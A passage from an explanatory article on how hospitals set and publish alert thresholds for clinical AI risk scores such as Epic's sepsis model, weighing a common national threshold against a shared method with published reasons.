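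- notice before any change to the scores, and time to test the new version silently
- permission to recalibrate the scores and publish the results

A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small independent hospital has much less bargaining power. Surveys of local testing suggest that it is also less likely to have anyone who can judge the vendor's answers. Small hospitals could negotiate together or adopt a standard contract that a larger buyer has already used.

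Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override alerts or reverse a tool's output. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helped assess requests for prior approval of treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These decisions were about payment, not diagnosis, but they show how hospitals can learn things from an ordinary log that they cannot learn from a tool's stated accuracy.

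### One threshold for every hospital?

If hospitals published their thresholds, the differences would be easy to see. A national body could remove those differences by setting a common threshold.

With a common threshold for sepsis alerts, patients could expect an alert at the same level wherever they were treated, and doctors who moved between hospitals would not have to relearn what an alert meant. Researchers could compare results without first adjusting for different thresholds. A hospital also could not raise its threshold just because staff were tired of alerts. A threshold based on thousands of cases from elsewhere could be much more reliable than one a small hospital had worked out from its own few sepsis cases.

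Some decisions already have a shared threshold. In England, national guidance recommends offering statins to people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 10% or more. Doctors estimate that risk with QRISK3, which researchers developed using data from patients across the country. The benefits and harms of statins are also much the same in every clinic, and prescribing them does not depend on whether a bed or nurse is free.

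Hospital alerts differ in all these respects, and a common threshold on the raw score would not even treat similar patients alike. For example, a national threshold of 25 for Epic's sepsis model would miss a larger share of cases at Michigan than at Emory.

A common threshold based on actual risk, such as 10%, would be fairer. But each hospital would need outcome data from its own patients to find the score that corresponds to a 10% risk, just as it would to choose its own threshold. This weakens the argument that a common threshold would save small hospitals work, because it would spare them only the decision about how many false alarms to accept for each case found, which requires no outcome data.

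### One method, with published reasons

Alternatively, every hospital could use the same method and publish the resulting threshold. Each would recalibrate the score, name the action that an alert triggers, estimate that action's benefit and harm, and calculate the threshold from those estimates. The World Health Organization gives similar advice to tuberculosis screening programmes.

This lets hospitals use different thresholds when that benefits patients, such as 10% at the well-staffed hospital and 25% at the busier one in the earlier example. Requiring 10% at both would harm patients at the busier hospital, while requiring 25% would leave treatable patients at the well-staffed hospital without an alert.

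Estimates of harm and benefit are uncertain, so a hospital could probably choose almost any threshold and then find figures to justify it. Publication limits this only if others can check the figures. A hospital that cites a lack of staff, for example, should also publish how many alerts it can follow up and what it is doing to increase that number. Otherwise, it could keep citing limited capacity indefinitely to justify giving some patients worse care.

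Local thresholds also make hospitals harder to compare, but better reporting would solve much of that problem. Each hospital could publish its results at its own threshold and at a common reference risk, say 10%. The busier hospital would still send alerts only at a risk of 25% or higher, but readers could see how many cases it would find at 10% and how many more alerts it would send. Along with PPV, each hospital should report the observed risk of patients just above its threshold.

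The most serious objection is the burden on small hospitals. A national or regional body could reduce this burden by publishing a recommended risk threshold for each common action, with the harms and benefits it is based on, and by helping hospitals with the statistics. Small hospitals could then use the recommended thresholds unless they had a reason to change them.

A common method with such a default is better than a common threshold when an alert's follow-up depends on local staff or tests. A common threshold is better when the action, its effects and the available resources barely differ between hospitals and each hospital's scores are calibrated. Neither proposal would work well without the information in the table, and after 28 December 2026 no federal certification rule will require US record vendors to provide it.
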